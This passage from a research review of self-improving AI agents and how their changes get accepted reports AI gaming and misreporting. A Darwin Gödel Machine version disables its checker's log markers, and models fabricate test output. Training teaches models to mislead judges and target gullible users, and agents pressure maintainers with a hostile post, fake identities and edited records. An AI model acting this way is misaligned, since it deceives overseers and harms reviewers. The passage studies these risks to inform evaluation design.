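The earlier comparison of sealed and disclosed scores also included a condition with no protection. Averaged over the six models, the final Breakout score was 9.1 with no protection, 15.4 with disclosed scores and 21.5 with sealed ones.

The average exaggerates the harm from disclosure, because one model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, accounts for about 60% of the difference between sealed and disclosed scores. It averaged 35.1 with sealed scores and 12.7 with disclosed ones, but its three sealed runs spanned 52 points. Without that model, the averages are 18.8 and 15.9. A gate with disclosed scores also beat having no gate for five of the six models, so an outside test is still worth using when the operator can't hide the scores.

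### How much of the gain comes from rollback

The sealed test combines two protections: it uses evidence from outside the agent, and it restores the old version after a rejection. An operator could still restore the old version after a rejection but use the agent's own tests to accept or reject modifications. Guo and colleagues ran this condition too, and in a smaller Breakout comparison they gave every condition the same number of proposals. The table shows final scores.

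| Model | No protection | Self-written gate with rollback | Sealed test with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

The self-written gate achieved about 80% of the improvement, which suggests that most of the benefit came from keeping old versions and relatively little from the outside evidence. The agents' peak scores are consistent with this. They averaged 14.6 without protection, 14.4 with the self-written gate and 15.8 with the sealed test, so all three groups found programs of similar quality. The unprotected agents then lost 6.9 points by overwriting their best programs, while the other two groups lost about half a point.

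However, the larger Breakout comparison of the same four models gave a different result. Average scores were 7.5 without protection, 10.1 with the self-written gate and 18.3 with the sealed test, so the self-written gate achieved only about a quarter of the sealed test's improvement. That comparison had three runs per cell but didn't equalise the number of proposals, so some of the sealed test's lead could come from extra search. Neither this figure nor the earlier one is reliable. The evidence supports using rollback in every case, but the added value of outside evidence could be anywhere from modest to large.

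Even a poor gate can help. Once an agent has found a good program, most further edits make it worse, so any rule that rejects a fair number of edits will protect it. Final performance is therefore a weak measure of how well a gate tells good edits from bad, since a gate can do well just by rejecting many edits.

A gate can't help if the agent never finds an improvement. On Pong, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 scored −21 both with and without the sealed test. The sealed test improved the final score in nine of the 12 comparisons on games other than Breakout, made no difference in these two and slightly worsened it in one.

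### Asking for more evidence before accepting

Even if the agent can't write the test, worthless changes will be accepted if the acceptance rule doesn't account for noise. The usual rule keeps a candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose the two versions are equally good but give different results on 10 of 40 test questions. The candidate then has about a 38% chance of winning at least six of those ten by luck and being accepted.

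In the earlier example of 40 worthless edits, false acceptances became rarer over time because each edit had to beat the best score so far. If the loop instead rescores both the current version and the candidate in every round, each worthless candidate has the same 38% chance of being accepted, so 30 of them would produce about 11 false acceptances.

#### A test based on betting

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a stricter rule based on an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the candidate is better than the incumbent. Both versions answer the same questions, and the rule ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, the gambler stakes a fraction λ of current wealth:

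- If only the candidate is right, wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ.
- If only the incumbent is right, wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ.

The loop accepts the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false acceptance rate the operator will tolerate. If the questions run out first, it rejects the candidate.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best, so the gambler's average wealth never rises above 1. Wealth can't go below zero, so if more than one gambler in 20 reached 20, their wealth alone would push the average above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. This holds however often the operator looks at the running total, so the operator can stop the test as soon as the answer is clear.

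ZayxShawn uses λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, so a win multiplies wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the target is 20. Seven straight wins give 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1, just short of the target, and eight give about 25.6, which passes. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins, because nine would leave its wealth at 19.2. A passing candidate must therefore win at least eight more questions than it loses, which is a fifth of a 40-question test.

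#### What the test caught

The experiments used three small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) to solve school mathematics problems. Another model proposed edits to their instructions, a 40-question test determined which edits to keep, and the result was measured on 120 new questions.

In the first setting, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain. The ordinary rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them failed to help on the fresh questions. In all five runs, the betting test accepted only the one valuable edit. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules produced a gain of 57 percentage points. With the larger model, the betting test produced a gain of 74 points and the ordinary rule 54, but the ordinary rule's results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

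In the second setting, no large gain was available, and the models answered with some randomness. The ordinary rule accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% failed to help. The smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy. With the largest model, none of the accepted edits helped, but accuracy did not change. The betting test accepted fewer than one edit per run.

These settings suit a cautious rule, because one had a single improvement too large to miss, and in the other a rule that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as the betting test in both. The betting test's advantage is early stopping, which cut the number of evaluations by about 18% compared with the ordinary rule.

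Small gains are harder to detect, and a self-modifying system that already works fairly well will mostly have small gains left to find. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, the betting test captured 14 of them. The ordinary rule captured all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted did harm. With a stake of 0.5, the gambler's wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the questions on which the versions differ, so a candidate that wins 60% will usually fail even though it is better than the incumbent. With a stake of 0.2, that candidate would have a good chance of passing after about 150 such questions.

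#### Using the same questions again

The 5% limit applies to one candidate at a time, so 100 worthless candidates could still produce up to five false acceptances on average. Earlier results also shape later candidates, so if the loop keeps using the same questions, the later ones are no longer independent of the test. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't cover this.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to repair it, and the solution gives a mathematical reason for telling the agent only whether each candidate passed. If the loop tests one candidate per round, ten rounds of pass-or-fail verdicts can produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories. The test questions can influence the next candidate only through the history of verdicts, so a test that allows for every possible history remains valid. Detailed scores would create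 far more histories to allow for.

With one candidate per round, the false acceptance rate allowed in round t, after p earlier acceptances, is:

α × 1/[t(t + 1)] × 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] ÷ C(t − 1, p)

The last term, C(t − 1, p), is the number of ways the earlier acceptances could be distributed among the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05, the allowance starts at 0.0125 and falls to about 0.0000007 by round 11 if two candidates have already passed. If the whole allowance goes to the decision to accept, a candidate needs seven straight wins in the first round and 21 in the eleventh.

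Such a rule needs a lot of data. Sun and colleagues tested it on a program that classifies forest land, using at least 2,000 evaluation examples and 200 rounds with up to eight candidates each. The rule made no false acceptances, while up to 20.7% of acceptances under the other rules were false. The program's final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best achieved under the other rules.

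### A stricter test of the wrong thing

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how much improvement a strict rule blocks. Liu and Long ran 411 loops in which agents could edit their own instructions. A paired significance test on 40 tasks accepted a real gain of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions, while the ordinary rule accepted it in 96%. Loosening the test's false acceptance rate from 5% to 20% raised its acceptance of the gain to 54%.

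The instructions included four safety rules that overlapped. In one environment, for example, they told the agent to check who owned a password before using it and to use only the requester's passwords. Either rule could prevent harm by itself, so deleting one had almost no visible effect. In one loop, a gate that checked for harm on every relevant task in its batch accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with the original model, and in 57.5% when So and colleagues gave the same instructions to a weaker model.

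In the second environment, one safety rule lowered the agent's task success by about 15 percentage points, because the agent had to ask an owner who sometimes didn't reply. With 20 tasks per decision, all six agents stayed protected under the significance test. With 40 tasks, all six lost their protection, because the larger test was better at correctly detecting that deleting the rule raised task success, and so the deletion passed. More data makes an acceptance rule better at finding whatever the signal rewards, including shortcuts the operator would have refused. The agents kept their protection when So and colleagues made the safety rules read-only.

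### Metrics that the system helps to make

So far, the evidence favours keeping the system away from its evaluator. But many tasks have no ready-made evaluator to protect, and a fixed one can become too easy. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a method in which the evaluator evolves alongside the agent and gets harder as the agent improves. It argues that a fixed test limits how far an agent can progress.

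*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for a metric that a system partly builds itself. The system develops a library of reusable instructions while building the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. The system searches for combinations that agree with ten reference items and with the consensus across a larger set of unlabelled outputs. It then checks the result against further reference items that the search never reads.

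The comparison was with the same system guided by correct answers or, where none existed, by the best available scoring rubric. In writing code, querying company databases and writing reports, the self-made metric preserved between 88% and 110% of the gain. Results above 100% can occur because the comparison rubric for reports was imperfect and all such measurements are noisy.

Ten reference items is very few, and if the result holds up, a team could get most of the benefit of a good metric from an afternoon of careful labelling. But the metric depended on safeguards based on those items. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards, it degenerated into a detector that found nothing. In the report-writing task, the instructions evolved to exploit the rubric, and only an independent judge caught the problem. After the system added one detector to fix this, a judge preferred the new reports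 to the original ones in 77% of the comparisons where it had a preference. The 77% figure also comes from a model, so it is weaker evidence than the results on code, where tests can check whether a program works.

This is more consistent with the sealed-test experiments than it first appears. In both designs, the system writes most of its own tests, which are checked against something it cannot write. The designs differ in how much outside evidence they use and where they apply it. Guo and colleagues use it to check every candidate, while Zhang and colleagues use it mainly to check the metric.

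When the metric can change, a rising score may mean that the system has improved or that the standard has changed, an ambiguity that a fixed test avoids. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends saving old versions of the system and scoring them with both the old and the new evaluator. This makes the scores comparable, but an operator still needs an independent reference to know whether either evaluator is right.

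### From simulated users to human reviewers

None of these experiments had a person accept or reject anything, and there is reason to doubt that the results would apply unchanged to the library agent and its two maintainers.

A maintainer who only reads a patch and its description has much the same evidence as Park and Choi's judge, which was limited to transcripts and accepted four of ten changes that did not help. Maintainers can do better by running the code, and they may know things about their users that aren't recorded in any file. A particular merge may reflect that knowledge or just a quick read, depending on the maintainer and the patch.

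The agent also could not persuade the simulator or the games. Its explanation of a change had no effect on the sign-up count, and repeated submissions cannot fatigue a hidden Breakout game. So the experiments estimate the value of an evaluator that an agent can influence only through what it built, but not the value of one that reads the agent's prose, as the maintainers do in the library agent's case.

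The signals also differ in how much evidence they provide. A game can easily be run thousands of times and gives a result within minutes, while human decisions arrive slowly and vary with the reviewer's mood and workload. Park and Choi's simulator had neither problem, but they note that when a signal is noisy and delayed, a rule that accepts any increase can reject real improvements for lack of data.

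ZayxShawn points out that the betting test can use preferences between two outputs in place of right and wrong answers. The old and new versions of the library agent could each write a patch for the same bug, and a maintainer could choose between them without knowing which version wrote which. If the maintainers preferred the new version's patch 70% of the time, the test would need about 40 decided comparisons on average to accept the new version, or about 80 patches for two volunteers to read. If they rejected both patches every time, every comparison would be a tie, and the gambler's wealth would stay at 1 however long the trial ran.

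## Evidence that systems alter their scores or sway the people who judge them

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its developers found that it had reported passing tests it never ran. When they asked the system to fix this, one version got a perfect score by disabling the check.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an archive-based loop much like the one for hyperagents. Each parent version reads its own benchmark logs, picks a feature to add and writes it into a new version. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

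### Fabricated logs and a disabled check

The fabricated logs came from the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case, it wrote output showing six passing tests with a total running time of 0.001 seconds. It then wrote that the tests were fast because they only imitated the database program.

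Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account from the company that helped build the system, adds that the false output stayed in the agent's context, where the agent later took it as proof that its changes worked. The false output did not raise the agent's score on the benchmark, which runs its own tests on the finished patch.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the loop the new goal of stopping the model from inventing tool use. They ran it for 150 rounds and scored every version on three tasks. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran, so markers in text the model had composed showed that it was imitating a tool call. On each task, a version earned one point if its log had no imitation and a second if it used a tool in every call to the model, so a perfect average was 2.0.

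The agent couldn't see the code that searched for the markers, but it could edit the code that produced them. Version 114 replaced them with a different log format, although it was instructed to leave them alone. The checker then found no markers and awarded 2.0. Version 96 reached 1.67 legitimately, in a lineage that improved the logging and tried removing invented results from the output. A loop that selected on the score alone would have chosen version 114 over version 96, even though version 114 had not solved the problem.

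This is input tampering, since the scoring program stayed intact but received misleading data. The archive records every change, so Zhang and colleagues discovered the tampering by reading the edits and seeing that the marker lines were gone. A person can read 150 short edits, but probably not 150,000. Zhang and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that such hacks were more frequent when the agent could see the checking code, which fits the results on sealed tests.

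In a self-modifying system, later versions can inherit a disabled check, so any descendant of version 114 would have started without the markers. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives this inheritance as the main difference from ordinary cheating on a single task. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of agents that rewrite the software around a language model, lists other examples of tampering, including weakened test assertions and deleted logs. It recommends read-only evaluators and treats a sharp gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests as a warning sign.

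Selecting agents on a score doesn't always make cheating more common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a lineage of agents in which it became rarer. The test had 38 cases of writing fast low-level code, a kind of task not used in selection. The starting agent gamed its feedback in 21 cases (55%), a later version in 15 (39%) and a still later one in 12 (32%). An agent designed by people did so in 15 (39%). The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance. Nobody has identified which edits caused the fall, so an operator can't count on it happening again.

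### Error, selection and deception

A false report may be an error, a result of selection, or deliberate deception, and each calls for a different remedy. Selection can produce false reports if training or an acceptance rule keeps whatever wins approval and false reports happen to win it. In deliberate deception, the system has the correct information but reports something else to change somebody's decision.

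Plain errors should be about equally common whether or not they are rewarded. A behaviour produced by selection should become more common as training continues, and less common if the researchers reward the truth instead. Deception is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence about what the system knew. The best behavioural evidence is that the system changes its account when somebody starts checking.

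The invented test results look like plain errors, because they appeared when the context was very long and no score rewarded them. Sakana AI describes them as reward hacking, but the technical paper's explanation fits the facts better.

The missing markers are harder to classify. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a structured format. The comment could be a cover story or an ordinary programmer's note, and one edit isn't enough to tell which. Selection would have favoured version 114 either way, and an operator can reject it without knowing the motive.

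### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

Most evidence that AI systems sway human judges comes from studies of training that changes a model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at its task or only better at looking right. The model either answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice, or wrote a program. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct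 decisions and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, model of judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

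Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings, but an approval count could still rise. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 50 are correct both before and after training, and the judges approve every correct one. At the measured error rates, approvals would rise from about 65 to 74, and all nine extra approvals would be of incorrect programs.

In a pilot, the judges wrote two or three simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues imitated this in the programming reward, which the model earned by passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. The new programs were also harder to read. The judges spent slightly longer on them than on the earlier programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

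#### The challenge to these results

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later re-examined the code in an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The training program had cut the stories so short that GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of examples to lack the information needed to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings never saw the story. Neither it nor the model being trained could do much to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

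They reran the setting with general preferences, using a newer model that could reason before answering and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall, so they concluded that the reward hacking had gone. Defining reward hacking as a fall in accuracy is too narrow for an operator, who would also worry about a score that rises while accuracy stays flat.

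Wen and colleagues replied that they had set the limits intentionally, because real judges can't read everything either. That is true of many reviews, but their paper had presented the setup as standard training and hadn't mentioned the limits. Real people did approve more wrong answers, and that measurement still stands. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary training has this effect when the model and its judge can both see the material.

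The programming result is more reliable and is also the closest to the library agent's situation. The program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a smaller fault, and nobody has rerun that setting with a fix. But the result comes from only ten students. Nine of them made more errors after training, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues' experiments show that, under their conditions, training selected for answers that won people's approval. In a comparison where training rewarded true correctness, the model misled people far less often, as this explanation predicts. The experiments don't show that the model deceived people deliberately. For most of the story questions, the model had no way of knowing the answer, so it could hardly have been hiding it. A detector that reads a model's internal activity was almost perfect at spotting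 a model trained on purpose to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model, possibly because there was no hidden knowledge to detect.

### Learning which users to mislead

A company can train a model directly on its customers' thumbs up and thumbs down instead of paying people to judge answers. The ICLR Blogposts critique accepts that this has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-known example of the risk is the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

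Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the risk with simulated users. (Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues.) In each round, a small Llama model talked to the users, other language models rated its replies, and training changed its weights to favour highly rated replies. The next round started from the updated model, so the process resembled a self-modifying loop with user approval as its acceptance rule.

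In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. Through training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The library agent could mislead the maintainer in the same way when it describes a test that the maintainer won't rerun.

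In another setting, users wanted support for harmful habits. Williams and colleagues made only some of them "gameable", meaning that they would reward the assistant for encouragement. Even when gameable users were only 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. An audit of 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of including none of the gameable users. With only two maintainers, an agent could not hide such targeting among many unaffected people, but it could still learn which maintainer is easier to convince and send that person its weaker patches.

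Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with a language model helped somewhat more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The researchers built the users, so the study can't show how many real customers would reward such behaviour. They also wrote traits such as gullibility into the gameable users' background descriptions, which made those users easier to identify. The study does show that selection can produce models that find and exploit a weakness in a small group, if one exists. Evidence for deliberate deception is weaker. When the researchers let trained models write out private reasoning, some of it looked strategic, but most of it justified whatever training had rewarded.

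### How persuasive current models are

The studies by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues used small models that are now more than two years old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to how a current agent could influence a reviewer. It is based on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants.

Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament. They also moved it 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could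 win up to £1,000. In a separate study, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. A project that limits the length of patch descriptions might therefore remove much of a machine's extra persuasive power, though the machine would still be about as convincing as a coached champion debater.

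Expertise may help less than maintainers hope. The AI's lead over people was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more.

These figures can't be applied directly to decisions about merging code. A reviewer can often check a patch by running it, which is seldom possible with an answer to a policy question. Being persuaded also isn't necessarily a mistake if the information is sound. The researchers instructed the systems to persuade, so the experiments measure an ability, not how often an agent would use it unasked. But an agent that did use it would be trying to influence the decision on its own proposal, which is the case that decoupled approval can't correct.

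### Agents that put pressure on maintainers

In two incidents in 2026, agents directed actions at real maintainers of open-source software. Like the library agent, both were trying to get a person to approve a change, though neither was evolving its own code through an acceptance loop.

#### The matplotlib dispute

In February, an account run by an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. According to PC Gamer, the project had reserved that task for human contributors. Willison (2026) reported that the agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

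It is unclear how much of this a person directed. Willison took the reply as a sign of the agent's autonomy. The operator later said anonymously that the project was a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to Shambaugh's account of that statement, which Longterm Wiki has copied, the operator had set the agent's scope, given it its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so that no one company saw everything it did. The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. Because the statement is anonymous, it can't establish whether anyone suggested or approved the attack.

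Press coverage of this case is a poor substitute for the original accounts. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Ars Technica printed quotations from him that he never wrote. The outlet admitted that AI had fabricated them.

The incident shows that rejecting a patch can lead to a public attack on the person who rejected it. The agent wasn't necessarily being deceptive, since the post may have only reflected its instructions and context. When merges are counted as a measure of the agent's work, its motive matters less than how the attack affects maintainers' later decisions. A maintainer who expects a hostile article after every refusal has a reason to approve a borderline patch or stop reviewing patches from AI agents.

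#### The AISI evaluation

The stronger evidence of deception comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had internet access and the developers' safeguards against misuse were off. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action outside the exercise. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5.

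In the most serious case, an agent tried to get a harmful change into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI also mentions recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their authorised scope.

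No one had told the agent to deceive anybody, and its account changed under scrutiny, so this is better evidence of deliberate deception than anything in the training experiments. But there is serious doubt about what the agent believed. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it would have believed its opponent was fictional. Some prompts also contained errors that led agents to think the task had no permitted solution, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

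Almost everything known about the incident comes from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American and plans an independent review. The conditions were so unusual that the rate of nine in 43 runs does not indicate how often an agent would do this in ordinary use.

The false identities also weaken a common defence, in which a project treats supportive comments from several accounts as independent evidence that a change is useful. If the agent can create the accounts, it can write that evidence itself, even though it can't merge the change.

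### People often say no

One reply is that people often reject bad proposals. Both maintainers in the 2026 incidents refused. After training, the students judging programs still rejected 52% of the wrong ones. Even the persuasive systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested won over slightly less than half (48%) of the proposal's opponents.

The reply is right that human approval remains useful evidence, and it is strongest when people check the work itself. In the AISI case, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where persuasive messages couldn't affect what the code did. Zhang and colleagues caught version 114 by reading its code rather than its score.

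But an agent can easily try again. If a careful maintainer catches 95% of bad patches and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of 40 bad patches gets through is 87%. A loop that keeps whatever succeeded would then learn from any patch that got through. The public record may also make reviewers look more reliable than they are, because a refusal that leads to a dispute attracts attention, while a maintainer who approves a misleading patch may never find out. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

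A refusal also doesn't show that the reviewer recognised bad work. Shambaugh closed the matplotlib proposal because the task was reserved for people. An agent would find it hard to argue its way around a rule like that, but the rule excludes good and bad patches alike if they were written by machines.

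## What human acceptance of machine proposals measures in practice

Most decisions about agents' code never lead to a public dispute, but they leave a short record on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. An agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to a project, and somebody with permission merges or closes it. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these records, which show how merge counts vary when they aren't always zero.

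### Merge rates by agent

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, about twice as many as *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) covered seven months earlier. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The agents opened all of these pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025, so the data can't show how the newest models perform.

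*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5% of the pull requests in the subset, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open when Li and colleagues collected the data. The table shows merge rates from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) and whose account each agent uses, from *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026).

| Agent | Merge rate | Account that opens the pull request |
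|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | The developer who launched the agent |
| Cursor | 65.2% | The developer who launched the agent |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | The developer who launched the agent |
| Devin | 53.8% | The agent's own bot account |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | The agent's own bot account |

The three agents that work through a developer's account have the three highest acceptance rates. A developer who runs an agent on their own project may also merge its work, and can discard a poor attempt before anyone else sees it. The ranking may therefore reflect these arrangements as much as the quality of the code. The speed of decisions fits this explanation, since the median was less than an hour for Codex's pull requests, 9 hours for Devin's and 13 hours for Copilot's.

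The overall merge rate also depends heavily on which pull requests the researcher includes. Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the subset, and without them the rate falls from 71.5% to about 51%. Keeping Codex but leaving out pull requests that are still open raises the rate to 76.8%. Raising the popularity threshold to 500 stars then lowers it to 61%, based on the 11,048 closed pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). Studies of AIDev disagree about whether projects accept agents' work more or less often than people's, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) attributes this to differences in the agents, projects and thresholds the studies chose.

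Newer datasets have the same problem. Codex still accounts for half of the 71,677 pull requests in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), which warns that a pattern in the pooled data can differ from the pattern within each agent. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 18,375 pull requests made with an agent's help and 95,759 made without it, all from Java projects. The median time to merge was 0.6 hours with an agent and 9.7 hours without, even though the agents' changes were larger. But the typical project had three stars and three contributors, so many of these merges probably had no independent reviewer.

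### Comparing agents with people

In popular projects, the difference in merge rates between agents and people looks small. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that 76.8% of agents' closed pull requests were merged, compared with 82.8% of people's.

The gap in merge rates between agents and people can be much larger within the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares about 1,000 pull requests from agents, nearly all from Devin, with a similar number from people in the same five projects. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Once approved, about 95% were merged in both groups.

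Reviewers account for less than half of the 39-point gap between the merge rates of human and agent pull requests. Projects merged 61% of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved, usually because the author merged their own work, but only 12% of the unapproved agent pull requests. Together, these rates imply that about 21 points of the gap come from merges that no other person approved, so the gap partly measures who has permission to merge.

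Reviewers also respond to who submitted a change, and a self-modifying agent can't fix that by writing better code. In crewAI, one of the five projects, reviewers approved 72% of pull requests from humans and 11% of those from agents. More than once, the project merged a deletion from a human author after the same deletion had stalled under a bot account.

### Why projects turn proposals down

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* examined rejected pull requests by hand and found that they were rejected mainly because reviewers had abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or they failed to build or pass tests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises this research, adds that projects closed most rejected pull requests without commenting on the code.

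*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. If the library agent's maintainers had rejected all 40 of its proposals and the same share applied, about 14 would be clear failures. A loop that treated the other 26 as evidence of bad code would discard edits to its instructions that might have been fine. It would also miss useful lessons from some of those rejections, such as checking whether somebody else has already fixed the bug.

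### Patches that pass the tests

Many self-modifying agents rely on automated tests because maintainers are slow and scarce. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared maintainers' decisions with test results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 patches by people that the projects had merged long before. They could accept each patch or request changes, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written it.

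The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47, so METR treats 68% as a perfect score. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their decisions therefore reflect problems that the tests miss, including poor style, damage to unrelated code and failure to fix the bug.

Maintainer acceptance is also noisy, since the maintainers wanted changes to about a third of the patches that their own projects had already accepted. Most of these were probably close calls, because the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average. The conditions were also artificial, since the issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks, and no one revised a patch after feedback, although human contributors normally do. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. The newest model it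 tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### How an agent can move the figure by choosing what to file

The type of change strongly affects whether it is merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports merge rates of 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Devin's rates were 71%, 43% and 35%, so it could have doubled its merge rate by switching from performance work to documentation, without getting better at either.

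Agents already differ in the kinds of changes they submit. According to the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex submitted 59 documentation changes for every 100 bug fixes, while Copilot submitted 23. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that the advantage in merge rate that simple tasks have over complex ones shrinks as a project matures.

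#### Ten hard proposals against a hundred trivial ones

Suppose the library's maintainers start reviewing everything the agent files. They merge 4 out of 10 fixes for hard bugs and 90 out of 100 trivial changes, such as corrected spellings. Each hard fix saves the library's users 100 hours, and each trivial change saves them one.

| What the agent files | Merged | Merge rate | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
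| 10 hard fixes | 4 | 40% | 400 |
| 100 trivial changes | 90 | 90% | 90 |
| Both | 94 | 85% | 490 |
| Both, after the agent gets worse at hard bugs | 91 | 83% | 190 |

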